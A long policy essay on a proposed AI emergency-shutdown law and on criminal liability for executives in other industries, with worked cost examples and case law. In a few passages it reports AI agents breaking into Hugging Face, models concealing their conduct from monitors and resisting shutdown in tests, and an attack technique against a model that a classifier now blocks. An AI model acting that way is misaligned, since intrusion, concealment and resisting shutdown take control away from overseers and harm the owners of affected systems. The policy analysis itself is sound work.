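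Stopping a particular system that is misbehaving is useful even if people can download comparable models, as it was when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The gap between closed and downloadable models matters a great deal if the danger is an ability that criminals could use. Withdrawing a closed model on the day it first shows such an ability would leave roughly three to seven months before a comparable model is available to download.

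Those months are valuable only if defenders use them to fix their software. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during OpenAI's breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A ban on publishing weights would therefore also limit the tools available to defenders.

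A stolen copy would be even harder to shut down, because the authorities may not know where it is. An order to the developer wouldn't affect it. Investigators would have to find the thief's computers or persuade a cloud provider to look for the copy, and cloud providers generally don't inspect what their customers run. Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel has backed the British amendment on data centres. The amendment would help only if the stolen copy were running in Britain and somebody knew which building it was in.

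Stolen access is a much smaller problem than stolen weights. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a few members of a private online forum got into Mythos on the day in April 2026 that Anthropic announced its limited release. Anthropic could lock them out because it still controlled the model. Weights need to be protected before anyone copies them. The bill partly allows for this by treating a model that gains unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss-of-control scenario, but its list of covered incidents does not include ordinary theft by human hackers.

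### What stopping costs

Losing a chatbot for a few days is mostly a nuisance, but the damage can be serious when other software depends on the model. If a bank uses a model to screen payments for fraud and the model stops working, the bank's software must either let payments through unchecked or hold them all, and someone must have decided which beforehand. Doctors who rely on a model to summarise patients' notes can go back to reading the notes, but this takes longer, and their hospital may have planned its staffing around the summaries.

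Customers therefore need a fallback. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out that a business would need a second system that could switch to another model immediately. The easiest choice is an earlier version from the same developer. Anthropic's customers, for example, could still use Opus 4.8 in June. But instructions that work well with one model may produce errors or the wrong format with another. If every customer moves to the same alternative at once, its operator may not have enough chips to serve them.

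Milder measures are less disruptive, but each suits only some dangers. Throttling, or slowing a model's output, helps when harm grows with volume, as in automated fraud, but does little when a single action can cause the harm. Disabling a single capability is more precise, but the developer has to build in a way to do so beforehand.

Anthropic's repair in June was a measure of this second sort. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, which blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. Even this narrow measure stops more harmless coding requests than before. If the classifier had existed on 12 June, the government could have asked for it instead of cutting off the models, but developing it and getting the controls lifted took 18 days.

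Restoring access in stages also reduces the damage. The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, according to DW's report on the company's 26 June announcement. General access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

The June shutdown may have been a false alarm. Anthropic tested the technique in Amazon's report and found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but it listed the models, so others could check the result. The government gave no details of its concern in the directive. According to InfoQ (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials hoped for a quick fix and a return to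 general release. The public evidence supports Anthropic's account better than the government's.

A false alarm also affects which models customers choose. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, Andrew Bloster of the security firm Black Duck described a "chilling effect" and said that security leaders had become wary of depending on hosted models. The natural alternative is a model they can download and run themselves, so frequent shutdowns would move customers towards copies that no order can reach.

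### The decision in numbers

Expected costs make the choice easier to think about. The total for each option is

expected cost = C + p × (1 − e) × H,

where C is the cost of the interruption, p is the probability that the alarm is real, e is the share of the harm that the measure would prevent, and H is the harm if nobody acts. The company's customers pay C whether or not the alarm is real.

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. Suppose a real incident would cause $10 billion of harm and investigators need five days to find out whether an alarm is real. A full shutdown costs customers $100 million a day and prevents 80% of the harm. Disabling one capability costs $10 million a day and prevents half. If customers have a tested fallback, the full shutdown costs them $30 million a day.

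The probability that an alarm is real is often lower than people expect, because real incidents are rare. Suppose an incident is under way on one day in 1,000, and the monitoring system detects it 90% of the time but also raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Over 1,000 days, the system would produce about 0.9 real alarms and ten false ones, so about 8% of its alarms would be real.

| Option, with p = 8% | Cost of interruption | Expected remaining harm | Total |
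|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | $0 | $800 million | $800 million |
| Disable one capability | $50 million | $400 million | $450 million |
| Full shutdown, no fallback | $500 million | $160 million | $660 million |
| Full shutdown, tested fallback | $150 million | $160 million | $310 million |

Without a fallback, officials should disable the capability and investigate unless p exceeds 15%, in which case full shutdown is the better choice. With a fallback, that threshold falls to about 3%. Spending money on a fallback therefore makes a shutdown less disruptive and justified at a lower p.

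The result also depends on where the copies are. If most of the danger comes from copies the order can't reach, so that a full shutdown prevents only 20% of the harm, the total cost of a shutdown without a fallback rises to $1.14 billion, which is worse than doing nothing.

Much of the disagreement about kill switches is about H. Someone who thinks $1 trillion is at stake should prefer the full shutdown, even without a fallback, at any probability above 0.15%. At the other extreme, the bill counts unintended conduct that causes $100 million of economic damage as a covered incident. A five-day shutdown at these assumed prices would cost five times that much. Only the bill's requirement that an order be "proportionate" prevents such a result, and the Secretary would be wise to publish a method for applying it.

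### Noticing in time

A shutdown prevents little if most of the damage is already done, and several of the bill's triggers depend on somebody noticing conduct that a system is hiding. For example, concealment from a monitoring mechanism is a covered incident, but officials would hear only about failed attempts because successful concealment generates no report. Recent models have become harder to monitor, and some have resisted shutdown in tests, as Semafor and the supporters' statements from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu both mention.

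A company may also notice warning signs without understanding them. OpenAI's staff saw some of the worrying conduct weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, but its leaders did not grasp what it meant. Something similar happened at the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012, when faulty software sent millions of unintended orders to American stock exchanges and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. When engineers did intervene, they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working correctly.

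A government order is too slow to be the first response to a system acting at that speed. An official has to receive a report, assess it and consult two other departments, while OpenAI's model, by Lieu's account, carried out tens of thousands of actions. The company's own automatic controls have to act first, and they can reasonably act quickly if the steps they take are small and reversible, such as pausing one agent and cancelling its passwords. A government order is more useful afterwards, when a company is reluctant to go further or several companies need to act together.

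Stopping the model may not end the incident either. TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, told Computer Weekly that a shutdown does nothing about the weaknesses an agent has already found or the foothold it has gained in another network. He wants the switch to cover everything the agent "can do and touch". In practice, the company would also have to revoke the agent's access to other services and warn the owners of any computers it had entered. The bill requires notice to the model's operators and users, but not to those owners.

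### The switch as a target

Marlin also warns that a shutdown button at every large AI company would be "a prize" for anyone who wanted to steal it, forge an order or demand a ransom. An attacker who could switch off a model that hospitals and banks depend on could disrupt them all at once. A remote cut-off inside private deployments would expose copies that are now safe from this danger, which is another reason to leave control of those copies with their operators.

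A forged order may be the easiest of these attacks. June's directive was a letter that arrived early on a Friday evening. Like many fraudulent messages, it demanded immediate action and gave few details. The government and the companies should agree beforehand on how to confirm an order, for instance by calling back on a number that both sides already hold. Inside the company, a full shutdown should need two authorised people and leave a record that neither can alter. These checks take minutes, which is acceptable if automatic controls have already dealt with the most urgent part.

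Drills would show whether a shutdown would work. A company could withdraw a model from one region at a quiet hour, move customers to the fallback, and measure how long the last copy took to stop and how many customers' systems failed. It should also practise the restart. An auditor could then compare the company's list of copies with its cloud partners' records, because an unlisted copy is the most likely to keep running. The bill has the government verify compliance after an emergency order, when the consequences of having missed a copy are much worse.

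### Emergency stops in other industries

Lieu argues for the bill by comparing it to emergency stops for factories, subways, power grids and jet skis, and to recalls of food, toys and cars. The comparison is fair in principle, but the emergency stops that work well have features that AI mostly lacks.

American stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt all trading when the S&P 500 share index falls too far below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% pauses trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next morning. Nobody has to judge what the fall means, and traders know the rule and have programmed their systems for it. It worked as intended four times in March 2020. Pausing the market is also fairly safe, because people keep their shares and can trade them later.

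No comparable number exists for AI. Whether a system "pursues a goal" that its developer did not intend is a matter of interpretation, and the developer will often have the best evidence and the strongest reason to dispute the finding. Some narrower events are measurable, such as a monitor going offline while an agent keeps working, or an agent connecting to a computer not on its approved list. These would make good automatic triggers for a pause, but they wouldn't justify withdrawing a model from everyone.

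A measurable trigger can also change people's behaviour. In January 2016, China introduced stock market circuit breakers that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators dropped the system that same week. A common explanation is that investors hurried to sell before the halt. Similarly, an AI company may have less reason to look hard for incidents if its own reports can lead to a shutdown. Lighter treatment for companies that report early would help. Under the bill, the Secretary considers voluntary disclosure when setting a fine, but not when deciding on an order.

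Nuclear reactors shut down automatically when instruments detect dangerous conditions, such as excessive power or pressure. Many designs have four separate sets of instruments and require danger signals from two of them, so one broken sensor can neither cause nor prevent a shutdown. In common designs, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the rods fall in if the electricity fails. Operators rehearse emergencies in simulators, and regulators require regular equipment tests. Requiring two independent signals before a drastic step would also suit AI, and would greatly reduce false alarms in the worked example.

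A nuclear reactor can still be dangerous after it is shut down. Its fuel gives off about 6% of the reactor's full heat immediately after shutdown and needs cooling for a long time. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down correctly when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out power to their cooling systems and three cores melted. Similarly, a kill switch for an AI model may work perfectly and still cause harm if a hospital or bank depends on that model.

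Product recalls are the closest match to shutting down copies of an AI model that customers already hold. An American carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell the regulator within five working days, notify owners and offer a free remedy. Registration records let it find the owners. Taking a car off the road is also safe. But owners have to bring their cars in, and many never do. AI developers could keep equivalent records for private deployments, but not for anonymous downloads.

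### The fear of government misuse

Some critics worry more about how officials would use a shutdown power than about the AI itself. Townhall warned in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026) that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". The concern is reasonable, because June's directive came from an administration that had been in conflict with Anthropic for months, and even a short shutdown can permanently drive away a company's customers.

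Lieu replies that in June the government used export controls with no defined risk thresholds. His bill would at least require a covered incident and a proportionate response, and the company could challenge the order in court. Anthropic, while objecting to the June directive, also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

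The weakness in Lieu's reply is that his bill would add a new power without removing the old one. The bill doesn't limit the use of export controls, so an administration that couldn't show a covered incident could send another letter like June's. The Secretary would also have no duty to act, and could order one company to stop while leaving a favoured competitor alone after a similar incident. To answer the critics, the bill would need to make its procedure the only way to shut down a model within the United States, have each order expire after a week or two unless a judge extends it, and require the Secretary to publish the evidence with any dangerous details removed.

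## How are executives held criminally liable in other industries?

The fines in the AI Kill Switch Act would fall on companies, and ultimately on their shareholders. The Pro-Human AI Declaration also calls for criminal penalties for executives. Lawmakers have written such offences for other industries in at least five ways, which differ mainly in what a prosecutor must prove about the executive's state of mind.

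| Law | What the executive did | Mental element | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| US food and drug law (the responsible corporate officer doctrine) | Had the authority to prevent or correct a violation, and failed to | None, or negligence; lawyers disagree | 1 year |
| Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, section 37 | Consented to the company's safety offence, connived at it, or let it happen through neglect | Knowledge for consent and connivance; negligence for neglect | 2 years |
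| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, section 906 | Certified a financial report that did not meet the law's requirements | Knowledge; wilfulness for the higher penalty | 10 years, or 20 if wilful |
| Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, section 110 | Failed to take all reasonable steps to make the company answer its regulator | Close to negligence | 2 years |
| Britain's Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, section 36 | Took, agreed to or failed to stop a decision that made a bank fail, with conduct far below the standard expected | Awareness of the risk, which is close to recklessness | 7 years |

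### Guilt by position

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a company officer can be guilty of certain public-health offences that they had the authority to prevent, even if they did not know about them. The doctrine began with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a company that bought drugs, repacked them under its own label and shipped them across state lines. Some of the shipments broke the rules on purity and labelling. The jury could not agree on the company's guilt, but it convicted Dotterweich.

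The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that verdict 5–4 in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). The majority reasoned that somebody had to bear the risk of bad drugs, and that Congress had placed it on the people who could at least find out about it rather than on helpless buyers. If companies alone paid, a fine would become what a House committee had called a "license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate business". Justice Murphy replied in dissent that guilt is personal and that Congress had never mentioned corporate officers. The majority declined to say which employees count as responsible and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries.

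The case of John Park, president of Acme Markets, was a clearer test. Acme was a supermarket chain with 874 shops and about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to Park about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Its inspectors found similar conditions in Baltimore in late 1971, and still found signs of rodents there in March 1972. Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates".

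In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court restored Park's conviction by six votes to three. The prosecutor must prove the violation and show that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent it or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. The officer can argue that he was powerless, because the law does not require what is "objectively impossible". Once he produces evidence of this, the government must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Park was fined $50 on each of five counts. He had received a warning, and largely the same people ran sanitation at both warehouses, yet his case is often cited as proof that ignorance is no defence.

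The best-known modern case involved Quality Egg, an Iowa producer owned by Jack DeCoster, whose son Peter was chief operating officer. Some tests of the company's hens and barns were positive for salmonella in 2006, and positive results became more frequent until 2010, but the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010. Officials estimated that the 2010 outbreak made about 56,000 Americans ill. Inspectors found manure piled to the rafters, and investigators learned that employees had bribed a government inspector. Both DeCosters pleaded guilty as responsible officers but said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

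In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit appeals court upheld the DeCosters' sentences, with one judge dissenting. The majority considered the DeCosters negligent because they knew or should have known of the risk and of the need for more testing. It also said that Congress can dispense with proof of a guilty mind only if the penalty is "relatively small" and the conviction does not gravely damage the defendant's reputation. The judges accepted a maximum sentence of one year, contrasting it with a felony carrying two years, which another appeals court had found too severe. A drafter who wants long sentences would therefore be wise to require proof of fault.

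The reasoning about reputation fits egg farmers better than drug executives. The judges saw no sign in the record of civil sanctions beyond the DeCosters' sentences. Three executives of Purdue Frederick, part of the group that sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty in 2007 "solely as responsible corporate officers", according to Mondaq, and received probation, community service and fines. The government then barred them from doing business with federal health programmes for 12 years, which comes close to ending a drug executive's career.

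### When the executives knew

A salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009 caused by products from the Peanut Corporation of America was linked to nine deaths and more than 700 reported illnesses. The company's chief executive, Stewart Parnell, knew about the contamination. The company had shipped peanut products with false certificates saying they were free of salmonella, and prosecutors had emails in which Parnell pressed his staff to ship. A jury convicted him of fraud, conspiracy and selling adulterated food with intent to deceive. In 2015 a judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison, compared with three months for each of the DeCosters.

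Food law alone could not have led to a sentence that long. Its felony offence carries at most three years per count, whereas wire fraud carries up to 20. Prosecutors can already use ordinary fraud law when they can prove that an executive lied, so a special offence for executives is mainly useful when they can't prove what the executive knew.

### How often prosecutors use the doctrine

Prosecutors rarely use the responsible corporate officer doctrine against drug and device executives. *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers* (Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2022) searched court databases, Justice Department press releases and legal journals for cases since 2000 and found 13 prosecutions at six companies, about one every 20 months. Eleven executives pleaded guilty and juries convicted the other two. Jail terms ranged from none to nine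 months. The longest went to executives of Synthes, which ran an illegal trial of a bone cement in which patients died. According to Insurance Journal's *Healthcare Execs Facing 'Responsible Corporate Officer' Strict Liability* (2011), those executives did not admit to knowingly breaking the law.

Even the figure of 13 may be too high. In every prosecution except those of the three Purdue executives, the government also alleged that the executive had taken part in the misconduct or known of it. The two jury convictions came from a single case against executives of Acclarent, a device maker, and Ropes & Gray's *CEO Sentenced to Six Months in Prison After Park Doctrine Plea* (2020) does not count it as a responsible-officer case. On the other hand, the search excluded food companies, so it missed the DeCosters, and it could not detect cases where a prosecutor only threatened to use the doctrine.

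Large corporate settlements are a better measure of the legal risk executives face. Of the 16 largest that drug companies reached between 2000 and 2015 over violations of food and drug law, only Purdue's led to charges against executives under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. No executive in any of the 16 cases went to prison under that doctrine.

Such cases may become rarer still. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order that discourages criminal enforcement of regulations, except against people who knowingly break them and cause significant harm. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes strict liability offences as "generally disfavored". Sidley's *Strict Liability in the Crosshairs* (2025) notes that the order revives a policy from the end of Trump's first term, which President Biden had revoked. If Congress created a new offence of this kind, prosecutors might not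 bring cases under it until the policy changed again.

### Consent, connivance or neglect

Under section 37 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act, when a company commits an offence, such as exposing workers to an avoidable risk, a director, manager, secretary or similar officer is guilty of the same offence if it happened with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. Consent means knowing about the offence and agreeing to it, and connivance means knowing about it and ignoring it. The Court of Appeal held in *R v P* in 2007 that prosecutors can prove neglect by showing that the circumstances should have prompted the director to check whether proper safety procedures were in place. They need not show that the director turned a blind eye.

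In the leading case, *R v Chargot*, a jury convicted two companies and a director, George Ruttle, after a dumper truck tipped over on a farm in Lancashire and killed its driver. The House of Lords upheld the convictions in 2008, saying that neglect is fairly easy to infer when an officer controlled the conditions that created the danger. Ruttle was fined £75,000.

British prosecutors have used section 37 far more often than American prosecutors have used the responsible-officer doctrine, although it took them decades. A minister told Parliament in 1976 that there had been three prosecutions of directors under the new Act, all successful (Hansard, 1976). Cedrec's *More prosecutions for senior managers* (2012) reported 43 prosecutions in 2010/11, compared with a low of 10 during the previous 12 years. Convictions rose from five in 2005/06 to 35 in 2010/11, and courts gave three of those convicted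 bans of four to five years from serving as directors, according to Corporate Risk Systems (2012).

The rise was at most 330%, from the lowest figure, 10, to 43, though the trade press reported more than 400% in five years. The figures came from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, in reply to a freedom-of-information request. SHP's *More senior managers prosecuted for health and safety failings* notes that HSE cautioned it had not validated them. The trend is probably still real. Birketts' *Prosecutions of directors more than doubled* (2018) describes another sharp increase in later HSE figures, while prosecutions of ordinary employees fell.

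Courts could not imprison people for most health and safety offences until January 2009, when a new Act raised the penalties. Between February and September 2016, they passed 23 prison sentences on individuals for these offences, compared with an average of fewer than five a year since 1974. Judges suspended most of them, according to Kingsley Napley's *Increased prosecutions of individuals and more prison sentences in health and safety*. Directors are therefore typically fined or given a suspended sentence, often after an accident in which nobody died. Only seven of the 43 people prosecuted in 2010/11 faced charges arising from a fatal accident.

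### Signing a false statement

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 906, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify that each periodic financial report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's condition. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million.

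Despite its title, the U.S. Code section *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2015) penalises officers who certify reports falsely. The Business Crimes Bulletin (2002) pointed out within months of the law's enactment that, on its face, it contains no criminal penalty for refusing to sign. Any law that copies this design should also make failing to certify an offence.

The first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, an American hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five former finance chiefs admitted their part in the fraud. One of them, Weston Smith, pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification and was sentenced to 27 months in prison. Several of the five testified that Scrushy had directed the fraud, but in 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count. Four years later,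 a judge in a civil case found him responsible for the same fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

Scrushy's acquittal points to the main weakness of certification. An executive who signs a report can't claim it was someone else's job, but he can still say he believed it. Prosecutors have to prove he knew it was false, as in a fraud case.

There seems to be no official count of section 906 convictions. The Justice Department reported 1,236 corporate fraud convictions in the first five years of a task force set up in 2002, including those of 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 chief finance officers. It didn't break them down by offence, but its list of typical charges, which includes insider trading and backdating stock options, doesn't name false certification. Most of these executives therefore appear to have been convicted under older laws.

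### Ignoring the regulator

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* makes managers liable for an offence that is easier to prove, which is failing to answer a regulator's demand for information. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can send an online service a binding information notice. It can also require the company to name a senior manager who could reasonably be expected to ensure that it complies, and to warn that person of the consequences. If the company then commits the offence of ignoring the notice, the named manager is guilty too, unless he or she took all reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who never knew of having been named also has a defence, which the prosecution must disprove once there is enough evidence to raise it.

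Managers can also be liable if they deceive Ofcom or destroy evidence. RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* lists other routes to personal liability, including a consent, connivance or neglect clause like the one in section 37, and offences related to some duties to protect children.

No leading case exists yet, and Ofcom's known enforcement has been against companies. Kingsley Napley (2026) reports that Ofcom fined a file-sharing service £20,000 in December 2025 for ignoring a notice. The maximum civil penalty is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) describes a fine on the message board 4chan, with daily penalties.

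The Act's procedure makes it easier to fine a company than to prosecute it. Before anyone can prosecute a company for ignoring a notice, Ofcom must issue a provisional notice and then a final decision with a deadline, and that deadline must pass. Once Ofcom has fined the company for that failure, no one can prosecute the company for it.

Managers who live abroad are also hard to prosecute. By 26 February 2026 Ofcom had sent 197 information notices to businesses with American addresses, none of them through the legal-assistance treaty between Britain and the United States, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). A manager in California who stays out of Britain faces little risk of punishment unless the United States agrees to extradition, which generally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries.

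### Reckless bankers

Most of the people who ran the British banks that failed in the 2008 financial crisis had broken no criminal law. Parliament responded by creating an offence in section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*, which came into force in March 2016. The prosecutor must prove that a senior manager took or agreed to a decision, or failed to take steps to prevent it, while aware that it might cause the institution to fail. The prosecutor must also prove that the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position, and that the decision caused the failure.

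Each of those elements is hard to prove. Banks fail for several reasons at once, so a defendant can blame the market, the regulator or a colleague. Decisions usually go through committees, which makes them hard to tie to one person. Awareness of the risk is even harder to prove, because the managers who leave a record of considering it tend to be the careful ones. City A.M.'s *Jail bankers for failure?* (2016) called the offence an "unworkable paper tiger" on the day it took effect, but Doyle, in *The Reckless Senior Banker*, thought its value remained to be seen.

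A decade later there has been no publicised conviction, partly because few banks have failed. The British arm of Silicon Valley Bank probably counted as a failed bank when the Bank of England sold it to HSBC for £1 in March 2023, but its trouble started at the American parent. The section would cover the parent's executives only if they were also senior managers of the British bank.

Section 37 has one of the lowest maximum sentences of the five designs but produces dozens of cases in a busy year, while section 36 allows up to seven years in prison and has produced no publicly known cases. This is partly because workplace accidents are more common than bank collapses. The elements of the offences also matter, because safety prosecutors can choose a case where neglect is obvious and don't have to wait for a catastrophe.

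### Does the threat of prison change conduct?

Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim doubt that the responsible-officer doctrine deters much, because drug companies have kept breaking the law on a large scale. This is weak evidence either way, since nobody can count the violations that executives avoided. The doctrine was also used just 13 times in two decades, so its record is of little help in predicting how executives would respond if it were used every month.

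Studies of Sarbanes-Oxley come closer to measuring an effect. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) examined American companies' accounts from 1987 to 2005. Managers can inflate a year's profit through accounting estimates, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. This kind of manipulation increased until the Act passed in 2002, then fell significantly. Managers can also inflate profit by changing the business itself, for instance by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These changes, which are harder for auditors to challenge and can cost the company more, became more common after the Act. The study can't isolate the effect of section 906, because the same Act tightened auditing and the scandals had frightened companies, but it suggests that executives may replace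 the conduct a law describes with something just as harmful.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) offers a cleaner comparison, although it concerns money and not prison. It studies bankers in nineteenth-century New England, where changes in marriage law protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. Bankers who married after the change had less to lose if their bank failed, and their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s than those of bankers who had married earlier. Personal exposure does seem to make managers more careful, at least where they are likely to bear the loss.

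Surveys suggest that the threat of punishment deters some people and not others. Paternoster and Simpson (1996), in *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality*, gave about 100 business students and executives short scenarios involving offences such as price-fixing and bribery, and asked how likely they would be to take part. Those who thought the act seriously wrong mostly refused whatever the penalty, while the threat of punishment influenced the rest. The sample was small, though, and people may act differently when a bonus is at stake.

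Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) pooled dozens of studies in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, the broadest review, and found little consistent effect from new laws or punishments on their own. Combinations of inspection, advice and sanctions did better. Most of the studies were not experiments, and many measured penalties on companies rather than executives. Still, the evidence favours frequent checks with modest personal consequences over very long prison sentences that almost nobody receives.

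### Fines, paperwork and scapegoats

The best argument for personal liability is the one the justices accepted in 1943. Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim cite 105 settlements in which drug companies paid a total of $11.1 billion, an average of about $106 million, and note that the profits from improper promotion are nearly always much larger than the fines. Executives may have left with their bonuses by the time the company pays. One reply is that a law could take back the bonuses instead, without a criminal trial. That would work well against executives motivated by greed, but less well against those who are already rich or who believe the risk is worth taking for other reasons. Prison is also a penalty that a company can't take on for an executive.

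Critics expect executives to respond to criminal liability with paperwork, and after Sarbanes-Oxley companies did have layers of junior managers sign certificates for the people above them. This is partly waste, but it also forces someone at each level to say whether the numbers are right. Paperwork alone has also not protected executives whose practices were bad. Quality Egg, for example, claimed in its written safety plan to test its flocks but never did. A more serious worry is that offences based on knowledge, such as those in section 36 and section 906, encourage executives to avoid learning things. Neglect and responsible-officer offences don't, because an executive who should have asked is liable anyway.

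Lower-level employees risk becoming scapegoats for executives. American prosecutors often settle with companies through deferred prosecution agreements, in which they postpone charges and drop them if the company meets the agreement's terms. *Jobs and Punishment*, a study of public attitudes to white-collar crime, describes research that found only about a third of such agreements with public companies led to charges against individuals, most of them middle or junior staff. In 2018, five of 21 agreements led to charges against individuals.

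Careful definitions help limit liability to people with real authority. In *R v Boal* (1992), fire inspectors found serious breaches at a London bookshop while the assistant manager was covering for his boss, who was on holiday. He was sentenced to three months in prison under a clause worded like section 37. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because "manager" meant someone with real power over the company's policy, which he lacked. The Online Safety Act goes further by having the company name a responsible senior manager before anything goes wrong. That person must play a significant role in how the relevant activities are run.

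Juries are also less willing to convict a person than a company. Kingsley Napley gives a conviction rate of 74% for individuals in British health and safety cases, compared with about 95% for such cases overall. These figures exaggerate jurors' reluctance, because much of the gap arises from most companies pleading guilty while individuals more often contest the charge. Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim suggest that prosecutors avoid bringing strict liability cases before juries because they fear jurors will sympathise with individual defendants.

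Offering jurors a lesser offence can secure a conviction when they reject more serious charges. In the Acclarent case, the jury acquitted both executives of the fraud-related felonies but convicted them of ten misdemeanours each, which required no proof of intent. But a misdemeanour conviction may then become the usual outcome for conduct that deserved worse. FDLI's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* argues, by contrast, that executives need more protection from such charges, however cautious the Justice Department has been. A graded statute would address both concerns better than a single offence. It would set a short maximum sentence for neglect and allow a long one only if the prosecutor proves that the executive knew.

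## What would a prosecutor have to prove against an AI executive?

Some proposals for criminal law on AI would fine or suspend a company, and others would imprison whoever released the system. Few mention executives, so a prosecutor would usually have to show that an executive's decision met the definition of an offence written with someone else in mind.

### Fines under the GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, and it has 19 cosponsors from both parties. In May 2026 the Judiciary Committee sent the full Senate a rewritten version, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), which would create two federal crimes. The first is making a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or shows them sexual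 material. The second is making one publicly available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "solicits, induces, or coerces minors" to kill or injure themselves or to commit violence.

Hawley's original text was broader. It also covered designing and developing a chatbot, applied to encouraging suicide among adults, and required only a "risk" of solicitation for the sexual offence. The rewrite raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per offence but made both offences harder to prove.

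Neither crime carries a prison term, so federal law classes both as infractions, the lowest grade of offence. The fine applies to "any person", which includes companies. For Anthropic, $250,000 is about two minutes of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The bill has no rule for counting offences, so a court would have to decide whether releasing one bad chatbot to a million children was one offence or a million.

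The criminal fine also adds little to the bill's civil penalties. Under Hawley's own draft of the rewrite, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), a company that lets a minor use an AI companion could owe a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation, and the government would have to prove less than it would for the criminal fine. The Future of Life Institute's child-safety model bill has only civil penalties, even though the institute's declaration asks for criminal ones.

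### The British amendments

British peers went further on 18 March 2026, when the House of Lords voted 203 to 148 to make it a crime to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism, as de Wolfe reported for the radio station LBC. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, proposed this as one of a group of amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), she argues that when a chatbot harms a child there is "no perpetrator to pursue", because the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person.

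The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, a list of amendments disputed between the two Houses, gives the full wording. Anyone who created, supplied or made available a chatbot would have committed a crime if it produced illegal content or showed a user under 18 content harmful to children. Failing to assess or manage the risks properly would also have been a crime. The maximum sentence would have been five years.

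Lord Clement-Jones, who supported the amendments, called them "strict offences" in Hansard. Prosecutors would not have had to prove what the company knew, and a single bad answer would have been enough. Every general-purpose chatbot sometimes gives a bad answer, so most cases would have depended on the defence, which would have required the accused to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and had given users a way to report bad content.

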